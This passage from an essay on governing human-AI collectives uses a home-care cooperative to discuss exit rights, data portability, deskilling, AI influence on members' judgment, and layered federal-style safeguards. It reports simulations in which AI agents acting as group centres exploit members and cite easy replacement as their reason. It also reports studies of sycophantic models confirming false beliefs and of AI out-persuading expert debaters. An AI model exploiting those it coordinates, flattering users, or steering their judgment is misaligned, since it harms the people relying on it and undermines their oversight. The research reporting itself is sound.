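With the example's values, the right-hand side is about 48.5. A group of seven passes, because 7 × 6 = 42, but a group of eight fails, because 8 × 7 = 56. The centre's gain from exploiting one member is 1.96 whatever the size of the group, while its loss from a departure shrinks quickly:

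| Group size | Member's gain per round from joining, if treated fairly | Centre's loss if one member leaves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.10 | 47.5 | Not worth joining |
| 3 | 0.07 | 15.8 | Exit deters exploitation |
| 7 | 0.26 | 2.26 | Exit deters exploitation |
| 8 | 0.28 | 1.70 | Exploitation pays |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.11 | Exploitation pays |

Members therefore have most reason to join the groups whose centre would lose least if any one of them left. Dividing a population of 30 into groups of three to seven requires five to ten centres. A single centre for everybody would cost less, but one member's threat to leave could not keep it honest.

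The range can disappear altogether:

| Change to the example | Limit on m(m − 1) | Largest group that exit can discipline | Smallest group worth joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5 | 7 | 3 |
| α falls from 1 to 0.1 | 4.85 | 2 | 3 |
| L rises from 5 to 50 | 3.83 | 2 | 3 |

When only one exploited member in ten notices and leaves, or when members have to stay for 50 rounds at a time, no group is both worth joining and small enough for the threat of exit to deter exploitation. It is quite realistic that few exploited members would notice and leave (a low α). In Anthropic's market experiment, people whose agents ran on a weaker model rated their deals about as fair as people with stronger agents did, so most of them would have had no reason to go elsewhere.

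In a group the size of the cooperative, one departure would raise everyone else's share by about 1/90,000 of the total cost. With δ, L and α as in the example, exit would deter the centre only if the shared cost were more than 4,600 times what the centre could take from one member.

Large groups do not necessarily fall apart or treat people badly. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that audits, legal penalties, reputation or members leaving together could keep a larger group accountable. The model also measures a member's value only by their share of a fixed cost. A carer whom clients trust, or who can train others, is worth far more than that to a cooperative.

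### Thirty AI agents and their centres

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran simulations with 30 AI agents, all using the model GPT-6 Luna. No humans took part. In five runs a single centre controlled all the agents at the start, and in the other five every agent started independent. Each run lasted 20 periods and used the values in the example. Between periods agents could leave a group, join another or volunteer to lead one. An agent had to leave if its centre had exploited it.

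In 117 of the 200 periods, several centres had groups of three to seven agents at once, but the arrangement never became stable. Groups grew to as many as 14 agents, their centres exploited them, members left, and new groups formed. On average, only about a quarter of the agents were in groups of three to seven.

The centres also took most of the gain from sharing costs, which left the agents better off overall than if they had all acted alone. The centres' share was 91.9% after a decentralized start and 104.4% after a centralized one. A share above 100% means that the other members, taken together, would have done better alone.

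The formula predicts that a centre with three to seven members will behave well if exploitation always leads to departure. But in groups of that size, Luna began exploiting someone in about 21% of its decisions. This is probably because the formula assumes nobody replaces a member who leaves, whereas in the simulations other agents could join and former members could come back. Some centres explicitly counted on this in their written reasons for exploiting members.

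A comparison with GPT-6 Sol, a more capable model, supports the same conclusion. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave Sol 1,988 decisions that Luna had faced as a centre. Sol began new exploitation in 41.8% of them and Luna in 31.8%. Where only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations were mostly about how soon other members would fill the gap, while Luna's were mostly about the lasting loss if someone left. Such explanations may not reveal what caused a decision, but Sol's reasoning is sound. If a centre can immediately replace nine out of ten members who leave, its expected loss falls by 90%. In the formula, this has the same effect as cutting α to 0.1, and the largest group that exit can discipline again has only two people.

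The percentages are a poor guide to human groups, because people sometimes leave out of anger when they would gain more by staying, and they warn others. They also stay out of habit or loyalty. But how easily a member can be replaced matters to any centre that cares about its costs. A ride-hailing company with a waiting list of drivers loses almost nothing when one quits, while a care provider that has had vacancies for months may lose a great deal.

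### What a person has to take along

A person who leaves an AI system may lose years of accumulated information. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) uses "portability" to mean that people can take this context from one provider to another, as they can keep a phone number when they change carriers. Stanger argues that the ability to leave turns a provider's other promises, such as privacy, into rights.

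Users can move some of their accumulated context to a rival, so Stanger's further claim that they cannot do so at all is too strong. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes a simple method in which the user asks the old assistant to list everything it has stored about them, then pastes the answer into Claude. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a similar feature that also accepts whole chat histories from ChatGPT and Claude. As of April 2026, it was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. MemoryPlugin's *Claude vs ChatGPT vs Gemini Memory* (2026), a software vendor's comparison and so a weaker source, reports that ChatGPT could not import memories and had no dedicated way to export them.

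A pasted list is better than nothing, but the service the person is leaving produces it, and the person can't easily check that it is complete. The list can also transfer mistakes. If Ines's new assistant received the note that she wants shorter days, it might vote to give up another long-standing client. She should read the list before importing it and add that she would rather drive further than lose a client she knows well.

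Article 20 of the EU's GDPR lets people obtain a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, or have the company send it directly to another where technically feasible. The right applies to data the company processes automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators interpret it as covering records of what a person did, but not conclusions the company has drawn about them. Ines could therefore probably take her messages and past votes, but not her old assistant's predictions of how she would vote next.

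The Digital Markets Act goes further, requiring the largest platforms to give users of certain services continuous, real-time access to their data. Since September 2025, the Data Act has required cloud providers to make it easier for business customers to switch, and it is due to ban switching fees from January 2027. If the Data Act covers the coordinator, it should help the cooperative recover its own records, but it would not give the cooperative the supplier's model.

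Reputation is harder to move because its value depends on whether others accept it. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires member states to give workers a right to take their ratings and reviews with them, but it does not oblige another platform to give those ratings any weight. A driver with 9,000 good trips may therefore have to start again with the jobs the new platform gives to beginners.

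Some of what a carer knows also belongs to her client. Ines's notes on how her client likes to be lifted and which medicines make him dizzy contain his private information. Ideally, he would decide whether she takes the notes with her or leaves them with the cooperative.

### When leaving changes nothing

Ines might take all her records to a cooperative in the next town and find the same coordinator there. If it also moved long-standing clients to save driving time, she would have gone to the trouble of leaving and gained nothing. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish the number of centres from the variety in their behaviour, since many separate centres can make the same choices if similar AI models run them. Luna and Sol agreed on whether to exploit members in only about 66% of identical situations, so the choice of model can matter. The simulations did not test whether two centres that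 use the same model behave alike.

Two cooperatives with the same software could still offer carers a real choice if their members had set different rules, and different software might not be enough to create one. Carers could check whether the choice is real by giving each coordinator the same twenty past cases, including Ines's, and comparing the resulting schedules.

A person may also have lost the skill to work without any such system. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall, but it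 occurred among experienced doctors within only a few months.

People who lose skills find it harder to leave, even if their contract hasn't changed. A carer who could plan her own visits in her first year may have the same right to leave in her tenth, but leaving would mean relearning part of the job while earning less. If a centre can see this, it has less reason to treat her well. The loss can happen without anyone intending it, much as the mitochondrion's ancestor lost genes it no longer needed.

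Regular practice can slow the loss. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions allowed, because constant use of automated systems could weaken their ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. The cooperative could likewise have its carers plan one ordinary week every three months by hand. The schedule would probably involve more hours of driving, but the practice would help the cooperative stay able to leave.

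### Exit terms for the cooperative

The cooperative could let any carer leave with a month's notice and require the coordinator to hand over her records within a week. Clients would choose whether to follow her. To discourage carers from threatening to leave to win concessions, the same terms would apply to everyone, and a carer who cancelled her notice would return to her old conditions, as a state does under the EU ruling. The cooperative's contract with its supplier should also be short, since a five-year contract would give the supplier the same advantage that a large L gives the centre in the model.

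The members could also divide into small teams. Buurtzorg, a Dutch home-care organisation, already has self-managing teams of at most twelve people and a shared back office. A carer who disliked one team's decisions could move to another without losing her employer, her records or the savings from shared costs. She would also matter more in a team of ten than as one of a coordinator's 300 carers. Small teams would give Ines a real alternative only if each team could set its own rules about long-standing clients and the coordinator had to follow them.

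## When AI shapes the judgment that safeguards are meant to protect

A team of ten carers could have the right to set its own rule on long-standing clients and still adopt whatever rule the coordinator drafted. Votes, vetoes, refusal and exit are designed for members who have views of their own and need a way to act on them. AI can change those views without taking away any of the members' rights. Members could then vote freely for a proposal they would have rejected if they had learned about it another way.

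People have always formed opinions with help from newspapers, colleagues and party leaflets, so an AI's influence on them isn't by itself evidence of a problem. The danger particular to a human-AI collective is that one system may select the facts, write the options and advise every member, while its operator gains from the result. Quebecers who voted on independence in 1995 could read newspapers that disagreed with their premier, but a carer who hears about proposals only from an assistant has no other account to compare with the assistant's.

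### How officials steered emperors

Chinese emperors had the final say on everything but could read only a fraction of what their officials wrote. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses three episodes from their courts to explain how a ruler can keep the formal right to decide but lose the practical ability.

In the last years of the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao brought a deer to court and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials present what it was. Some said a deer, and Zhao Gao later had them prosecuted. The emperor could see the animal for himself, but from then on nobody dared to correct the chancellor about things the emperor could not see.

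The AI counterpart is a model that agrees with its user too readily. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so a model can learn to confirm a mistaken belief. Here the person being misled is also the one giving the rewards. Checking is also hard, though it takes time rather than risking lives. Verifying an AI's memo properly means going back to the original documents and redoing much of the work.

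Tang emperors lost control of which information reached them. After a mid-eighth-century rebellion, they needed to send military orders faster than the regular bureaucracy could manage, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs gradually began to decide which reports the emperor saw first. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, because a report of famine could not affect his decision to approve a campaign if it arrived afterward.

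Many AI systems that answer questions from a collection of documents convert each text into a list of numbers, calculate which texts are closest to the question, and pass only the top few to the model. This can leave out a relevant objection that is worded unusually, and the user then sees a confidently worded summary with no sign that anything is missing.

The Ming example concerns drafting. The dynasty's founder abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all power for the emperor, who was then left with far too much paperwork. Secretaries began attaching to each document a slip with a proposed reply, which the emperor approved in red ink. Rejecting a draft meant thinking the matter through and writing another, so the draft usually became the decision. Some later emperors left even the red-ink approvals to eunuchs.

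Niu compares this with *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case in which lawyers filed a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The brief looked like competent legal work, and accepting it was much easier than looking up every citation. The court fined the lawyers, who were still fully responsible for a text they had barely checked.

Ines faced all three problems in one evening. The coordinator wrote the rule, her assistant did not point out that it affected her client of four years, and she would have had to read the whole proposal after a day's work to find this out herself.

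### Fewer scandals or fewer failures

If officials or software absorb problems before they reach the top, a well-run administration might have fewer public failures even though it fails just as often. Niu looked for signs of this in ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. For each country and year, Niu checked whether a public database of AI incidents, compiled mainly from press reports, contained any incident, and compared this with the country's score the year before on a United Nations index of online government services.

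As a country's online services improved, it became less likely to have a recorded incident. A rise of 0.1 on the index of those services, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in that likelihood. But the evidence is weak, with only 80 observations and a main estimate that was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A second method gave a significant result, but it used only the six countries whose record changed from year to year. The UN also publishes the index only every other year, so the 80 observations include fewer than 80 separate measurements of it.

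Niu accepts that even a firm result would have an innocent explanation. A government with good digital services may catch mistakes before they hurt anybody, and from outside its clean record looks the same as that of a government that hides them. Niu doubts this explanation because of two scandals in highly digitized countries. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme demanded money from welfare recipients on the basis of a faulty automated calculation, and the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly through a risk-scoring system. Both went on for years before the governments stopped them. They show that a clean record can hide serious harm, but not how often it does, because nobody writes about the cases where there was no harm to hide.

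A collective can check its own record more easily than a researcher can compare countries. The cooperative could randomly pick 50 schedule changes that drew no complaint and phone the carers and clients involved. If ten of those people had lost something they cared about and never mentioned it, the members would know that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a change did no harm.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

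The largest body of evidence from ordinary use is in *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three ways in which a conversation could lead someone away from their own judgment:

| Type of distortion | What could happen | What counted as severe |
|---|---|---|
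| Reality | The person comes to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user |
| Value judgment | The AI's moral verdict replaces the person's own | The user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI |
| Action | The person does something that does not fit their values | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But if people had 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would involve it at that rate. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in conversations about personal matters. They made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but less than 1% of those on software, the most popular subject.

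Users mostly invited this. They asked "what should I do" or "am I wrong", took the answer, usually without arguing, and came back for another. In the reality cases, the AI more often endorsed what people already believed than invented something new.

These figures measure the potential for harm. When a patient follows a doctor's orders, the doctor's judgment could also replace the patient's own, and the patient is usually better off for it. The researchers found signs of actual distortion in far fewer conversations: 0.048% for beliefs, 0.018% for actions and none for value judgments. Some users regretted sending a partner or relative a message written by Claude, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret its advice, and someone with a false belief doesn't know that it is false.

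The classification was also approximate. Claude's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, from none to severe, so Claude could rate a conversation moderate when a person called it mild. The study examined only single conversations, so it cannot show what happens to someone who asks for advice every day for a year.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average, except where someone had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in experiments. People who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering model became less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the model's answers more highly. A supplier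 that judged its assistants by the carers' satisfaction could therefore make the assistants worse at protecting the carers' judgment. *Who's in Charge?* tested whether one of the scoring models used to train Claude favoured potentially distorting answers, and found that it neither clearly encouraged nor clearly discouraged them.

### When people follow bad advice

Finding out what people would have decided without AI takes an experiment, because conversation records can't show it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people short puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could ask a chatbot about each puzzle. The researchers had secretly set it to give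 the right answer on some puzzles and, on the others, the tempting wrong answer with a confident explanation.

| First experiment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot available | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on a little over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about four times out of five. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using it to aid one's own thinking.

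The four-in-five figure overstates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot gave the same wrong answer that many people reach unaided, so some who followed it would have made the mistake anyway. The fall in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, and it is still large.

Deferring was also a sensible way to score points. Having the chatbot raised scores by about 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered them by about 14 when it was wrong, so it raises the average score as long as it is right more than about 36% of the time. Today's leading models would get nearly all such puzzles right. But people lost the ability to notice when the chatbot was wrong, and they didn't realize it. Those with the chatbot were almost 12 points more confident than those without it, although their scores across all puzzles were only about 5 points higher.

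A later experiment used payment and feedback to make people more careful. Participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in a group without payment or feedback. This was a real improvement, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The method also requires questions with correct answers, so it can't be used to check Ines's preference for a client of four years over a shorter drive.

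Outside the laboratory, deferring to AI sometimes neither harms nor helps people. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues had people in Britain discuss their health, career or relationships with a chatbot. About three quarters of them later said they had followed its advice, but in the longer run they were no happier than people who had talked to it about something else.

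### Open and hidden persuasion

An AI can also try to change someone's mind on purpose, and in text it is now better at this than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted participants' agreement by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted it 4.6 points more. In another test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

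The AI outperformed the debaters mainly because it wrote more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

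When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a cooperative may vote the day after a conversation, and the rule would then be in force before opinions drift back.

Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during everyday use. They built a chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then ran the experiment for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal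 chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero. Hidden persuasion had little effect partly because the topic rarely came up. The researchers had picked one connected to jobs and money, and after five of the eight weeks they added an economics news story and suggested questions to bring it up more often, yet 40% of the group never encountered an argument about it. People who did encounter one shifted their views only slightly more, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a full discussion. They also rated the chatbot as a little more biased than other users did and were less willing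 to keep using it.

The gap between the two methods may be smaller in the long run. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately after it ended. If it faded as much as the effects in the other study did, about 0.05 standard deviations would remain after several months, not far above the 0.034 from hidden argument. This is a guess that combines results from two different studies, and the effect of hidden argument might fade too.

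The experiment's result is reassuring about general chatbots, whose users seldom discuss politics, but less so about a collective. A carer's assistant has the job of explaining proposals, so the chance to influence the carer, which was scarce in the experiment, arises at every vote. The assistant would not need to hide anything, because the carer expects it to recommend something. A supplier that wanted a rule to pass could have the assistants give full and fluent reasons for it.

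### When AI adds to agency

People who use AI heavily often feel more able to shape their own lives. This was the most common experience in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. A father in Singapore had felt helpless when choosing support for his autistic son because he did not know what to ask. After using a chatbot, he could question the clinicians and judge whether they were worth their fees.

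This is a gain in agency by any reasonable definition, and it addresses the kind of imbalance that weakens members of a collective. An assistant that explained the coordinator's calculations to Ines, or told her what to ask the board, would do the same for her.

Participants also kept using chatbots despite knowing that they make mistakes. One business owner asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors and found out ten hours before the meeting that it could not produce one. She wrote the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, because she credited it with much more important help, including in leaving a religious cult. An American medical student who had received a false figure in investment advice said that his trust could not break because he had never had any. These cases suggest that people have reasons to keep using AI other than believing whatever it tells them.

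The study recruited people who already used AI every day, so it missed those who had tried it and given up. Several of its researchers also work at Google, which sells such systems. Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable is different from being more capable, and in Shaw and Nave's study, participants' confidence rose more than their scores justified. In the diaries, people with unstable lives and little support reported the largest gains, and they also used chatbots with the fewest limits. They may have the most to gain from good advice, but they have fewer people around them who would notice if the advice was wrong.

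### Why a hundred delegates can count as three

A group also benefits when its members think separately, because their mistakes then tend to cancel out. This benefit shrinks if they all consult similar models.

In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave more than 70 language models open-ended requests that have many good answers. When they repeatedly asked 25 models from different companies for a metaphor about time, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver." Across a larger set of requests, different companies' models often gave answers that were close in meaning and sometimes shared whole phrases. The models are now a year or more old, and newer ones may vary more, but switching suppliers may bring less variety than one would expect. *Who's in Charge?* cites two studies from 2024 which found that people who write or brainstorm with AI can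 also end up with more similar results.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much similarity costs. Suppose n delegates each estimate the same quantity, such as the driving time a new rule would save. Their errors are equally large on average, with variance σ², and the errors of any two delegates have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one delegate's error gives no hint of another's, and 1 means that they always err together. The variance of the group's average is then:

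σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m fully independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 delegates and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

| Number of delegates | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
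| 300 | 300 | 18.8 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Adding delegates eventually makes little difference, because they can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If that correlation were 0.3, the cooperative's 300 assistants would be worth only about 3.3 independent ones. If each assistant is right 60% of the time about whether a rule will reduce driving, a majority of 300 independent assistants would almost always be right, but a majority of three would be right only about 65% of the time. A 290-to-10 vote by the cooperative's assistants would therefore look overwhelming but be little more reliable than the opinion of a small committee.

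The 0.3 figure is only an illustration. The correlation between errors cannot be inferred from similar wording, and nobody has measured it for delegates like these. People's errors are correlated too, especially if they read the same newspaper or sit in the same break room. The formula also applies only to questions of fact or prediction. If 290 carers really want shorter days, their agreement is not an error, and each of them should count in full.

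### Protecting judgment, and what it costs

Chinese emperors eventually found a partial answer to the problem of filtered reports. From the late seventeenth century, Qing emperors had certain officials write to them secretly, bypassing the secretariat, so the emperors could compare accounts. This meant long nights of reading for the emperor, and every remedy for AI's influence on judgment takes similar effort.

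One safeguard is to show people what the system left out. For important decisions, Niu proposes that the system list the documents it used, those it found but excluded, and those it cut short, with a standard reason for each exclusion. Someone could then check whether it keeps leaving out a certain kind of objection. A carer will not read such a list for every proposal, but the cooperative's panel could examine a few each month. The carer needs something much shorter, such as the strongest objection and a line naming any client she might lose. More information isn't always better, since AI was so persuasive in the debating experiments because it made so many claims.

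Another is to ask for the person's own view before showing the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that steps like this, such as making people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People liked these designs less, and those who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. Ines's assistant could have asked her whether she would give up any client for a shorter day. She would have answered in a few seconds, without being influenced by the assistant's view.

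Forming a view on a whole proposal takes longer. If each of the 300 members spent five minutes on it, one vote would take 25 hours that could have gone to clients, and forty such votes a year would take 1,000 hours. The members could reserve the procedure for the few proposals that affect protected decisions, or draw 30 members at random to study a proposal without AI and publish their views before the others vote. At five minutes each, those 30 would need two and a half hours in total. If their errors had a correlation of 0.05, they would be equivalent to about 12 independent judges, compared with 3.3 for all 300 assistants in the example above.

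Asking first would also let the cooperative measure its assistants' influence. A random half of the members could state their view before reading the assistant's summary, and the other half afterwards. With 150 people in each half, a difference of less than about 12 percentage points could easily be chance. The test would therefore miss an effect as small as the one the hidden arguments had on basic income, but would probably detect one as large as the open conversation had.

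Practice without AI protects the ability to judge as well as the ability to leave. Not every lost skill matters for this. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of navigating by the stars, which people can forget without losing control of where they go. A carer can let software work out the quickest route, but she should keep in practice at noticing when a schedule is bad for a client, because everyone else in the system might miss it. When the cooperative plans a week by hand, the carers could also discuss that week's proposals without summaries, and accept that the meeting will run late.

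Deliberate mistakes can keep people alert between these exercises. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert an image of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag, then immediately show the screener that it was a test. The cooperative could similarly plant an error in one summary in twenty, such as leaving out an obvious drawback, and correct it before voting opened. This would give carers some of the immediate feedback that helped Shaw and Nave's participants. It would also take up their time, and some would resent being tested, so they should vote on it first.

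Niu expects companies to avoid such delays when their rivals are faster, and suggests that governments require them through regulation and their own purchasing rules. Delay can also hurt people, since a client who needs a visit tonight cannot wait for 30 members to deliberate. The coordinator could fill that visit at once and leave next month's assignment to people who have had time to think about it.

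## Combining safeguards so that they do not fail together

The cooperative could by now have many protections, including protected pairings, a panel, an agreement to refuse together, terms for leaving and an occasional week planned by hand. Each has gaps. In *The Robust Federation*, the political scientist Jenna Bednar (2009) argues that safeguards work as a system to protect a federation, because they cover different breaches, punish to different extents and fail in different circumstances.

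### What each safeguard can stop

Governments break a federal bargain in three main ways. The centre can encroach on the states' powers, and a state can shirk what it owes or shift burdens onto its neighbours, for instance by polluting a river that flows into them. Bednar groups the safeguards against these breaches as structural, popular, political and judicial. Governments can also retaliate against each other directly. The table shows how each one works against an encroaching centre, with weaknesses that have appeared in real federations.

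| Safeguard | What it does to the centre | When it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Structural, such as a second chamber | Blocks or delays a measure | The same interests control every branch |
| Popular, through elections | Removes the government, but only every few years | Voters can't tell who is responsible, or they want what the centre is offering |
| Political, through parties | Costs national politicians the support of state colleagues | National leaders control careers at both levels |
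| Judicial | Cancels one law or order | The government ignores the ruling, or the judges share its view |
| Retaliation by states | Withdraws money or cooperation | The breach is too small to justify the cost |

Schnabel, in *Theoretically Strong, Empirically Weak?*, adds regular dealings between governments to the list of safeguards. They are strong in theory, but in a comparison of nine federations their strength varied, partly with how committed governments were to coordinating.

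A safeguard against one breach may do nothing about another. In spring 2020 President Trump told American governors to find their own medical supplies, and the states began bidding against each other. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Federalism' was a word of the week* (2020), an article by Bednar, describes an Illinois official in a McDonald's car park handing over a $3.4 million cheque for masks before another state could outbid Illinois. Courts can cancel an order that goes too far, but they can rarely make a government coordinate. Protected pairings would likewise be no help if a coordinator stopped finding cover for sick carers.

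Elections can even encourage a central government to encroach on the states. In *Credit Assignment and Federal Encroachment*, Bednar considers a central government that voters will re-elect only if its results score at least, say, 8. Suppose it can predict its score on its own tasks to within half a point. If it expects a 9, it has no reason to gamble. If it expects a 7, it will certainly lose, so it might take over a state's task. It expects to score only 4 on that task, but the result could fall anywhere from −1 to 9, which gives it a one-in-ten chance of reaching 8. (The 7, 4 and 8 are Bednar's, and the ranges are invented.) Voters may also credit it with work that a capable state government did.

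Voters therefore restrain a government that is doing well but can tempt a desperate one to encroach. This is why Bednar thinks courts may have to step in. Similarly, a supplier about to lose the cooperative's contract might let its coordinator take on something new and risky.

### Small penalties and large ones

The book's chapter *Complementarity* compares safeguards to tools, each suited to a different job. Courts punish lightly, while retaliation between governments quickly becomes unwieldy and suits only major breaches. Another chapter, *The Safeguards of Federalism*, explains that retaliation also hurts the governments that use it, so it does little to stop everyday breaches, and that threats can escalate. The Articles of Confederation relied on retaliation alone, which Bednar says is why the American states complied so poorly.

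An invented example shows why the cooperative needs both safeguards. Suppose its supplier gains $200 each time the coordinator moves a protected client, and would gain $10,000 by ignoring the pairing rule altogether. The panel can fine the supplier $500. The carers can refuse to cooperate, which would cost the supplier $50,000 and the carers $20,000. They would accept that loss to save the whole rule but not to save one pairing.

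| Penalties available | Moving one client | Ignoring the whole rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine only | Does not pay | Pays |
| Joint refusal only | Pays, because the carers won't act | Does not pay |
| Both | Does not pay | Does not pay |

If the large penalty were the only safeguard, the supplier could move one client at a time until the rule had no effect. Much of the centralization in federations happened in similarly small steps, none of them worth a crisis. With only the fine, the supplier could pay $500 and keep the rest of its $10,000, or refuse to pay at all. The threat of joint refusal gives the supplier a reason to pay the fines, and an unpaid fine is a clear signal for the carers to act together.

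### False alarms

Adding safeguards also has a drawback, which Bednar examines in the chapter *Redundancy*. A safeguard can be triggered by a mistaken reading of what happened, or react at the wrong point because it exists mainly for some other purpose. Voters, for instance, may care far more about the economy than about the division of powers. If safeguards react too rarely, governments take advantage. If they react too often, members become frustrated and find independence more attractive.

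Suppose three independent monitors each miss 20% of real breaches and raise a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases. The results depend on how many of them must agree before anyone acts:

| Alarms required | Real breaches missed | Harmless cases punished |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Three | 48.8% | 0.01% |

No row is good enough for every purpose, but the cooperative can use more than one. A single alarm could lead to a panel hearing, where a mistake wastes an hour of everyone's time. The carers could require two alarms from separate sources before they stopped cooperating.

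### Why several safeguards did not stop centralization

According to Bednar's opening chapter, *Constituting the Robust Federation*, good safeguards prevent manipulation but allow beneficial adjustments, so the theory does not promise fixed boundaries. Switzerland and the United States centralized heavily despite having several formal safeguards at once, but this does not necessarily count against the theory. Swiss voters who approved a national pension, for example, were arguably making a beneficial adjustment.

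This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test because a supporter can call any loss of power an adjustment. A fairer test would set the criteria beforehand, such as whether the units agreed to the change and whether they could reverse it.

The safeguards may also have failed for a shared reason. Referendums, elections, parties and, in the long run, courts all follow public opinion, so they gave way together once most voters wanted uniform services. Bednar comes close to this explanation in a later paper, *Polarization, diversity, and democratic robustness* (2021). The paper argues that democracy's safeguards depend on a diversity of interests, which James Madison took for granted when he helped design the American constitution. Hostility between parties reduces that diversity, but federalism preserves some of it because state and national politicians may want different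 things even when they belong to the same party.

In the 2020 article, Bednar warned that safeguards "may simultaneously fail" if courts, parties and the branches of government all think alike and the public is apathetic or ill-informed. More recently, Bednar has emphasized habits more than institutions. The Ford School's *Can federalism help overcome polarization?* (2026) reports a speech in which Bednar said that democracy's informal agreements last because ordinary people trust one another and show restraint, and that laws and courts do not enforce these agreements.

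Diversity can also protect injustice. Bednar (2026) acknowledges in *The 'Double Security' of Democracy* that the same independence that lets American states obstruct authoritarian rule has also given racism a foothold in government. A carer could likewise use protected pairings to avoid clients of another race, so the cooperative would still need a central rule against discrimination that no protected decision could override.

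### When one fault disables everything

In what engineers call a common-cause failure, one event disables several protections at once. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had thirteen emergency generators, but the 2011 tsunami left only one in service. That generator, which was air-cooled and stood on higher ground, helped keep two of the six reactors safe. A second air-cooled generator on higher ground would have been worth more than twelve more of the kind that failed.

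The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose each of three safeguards fails 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

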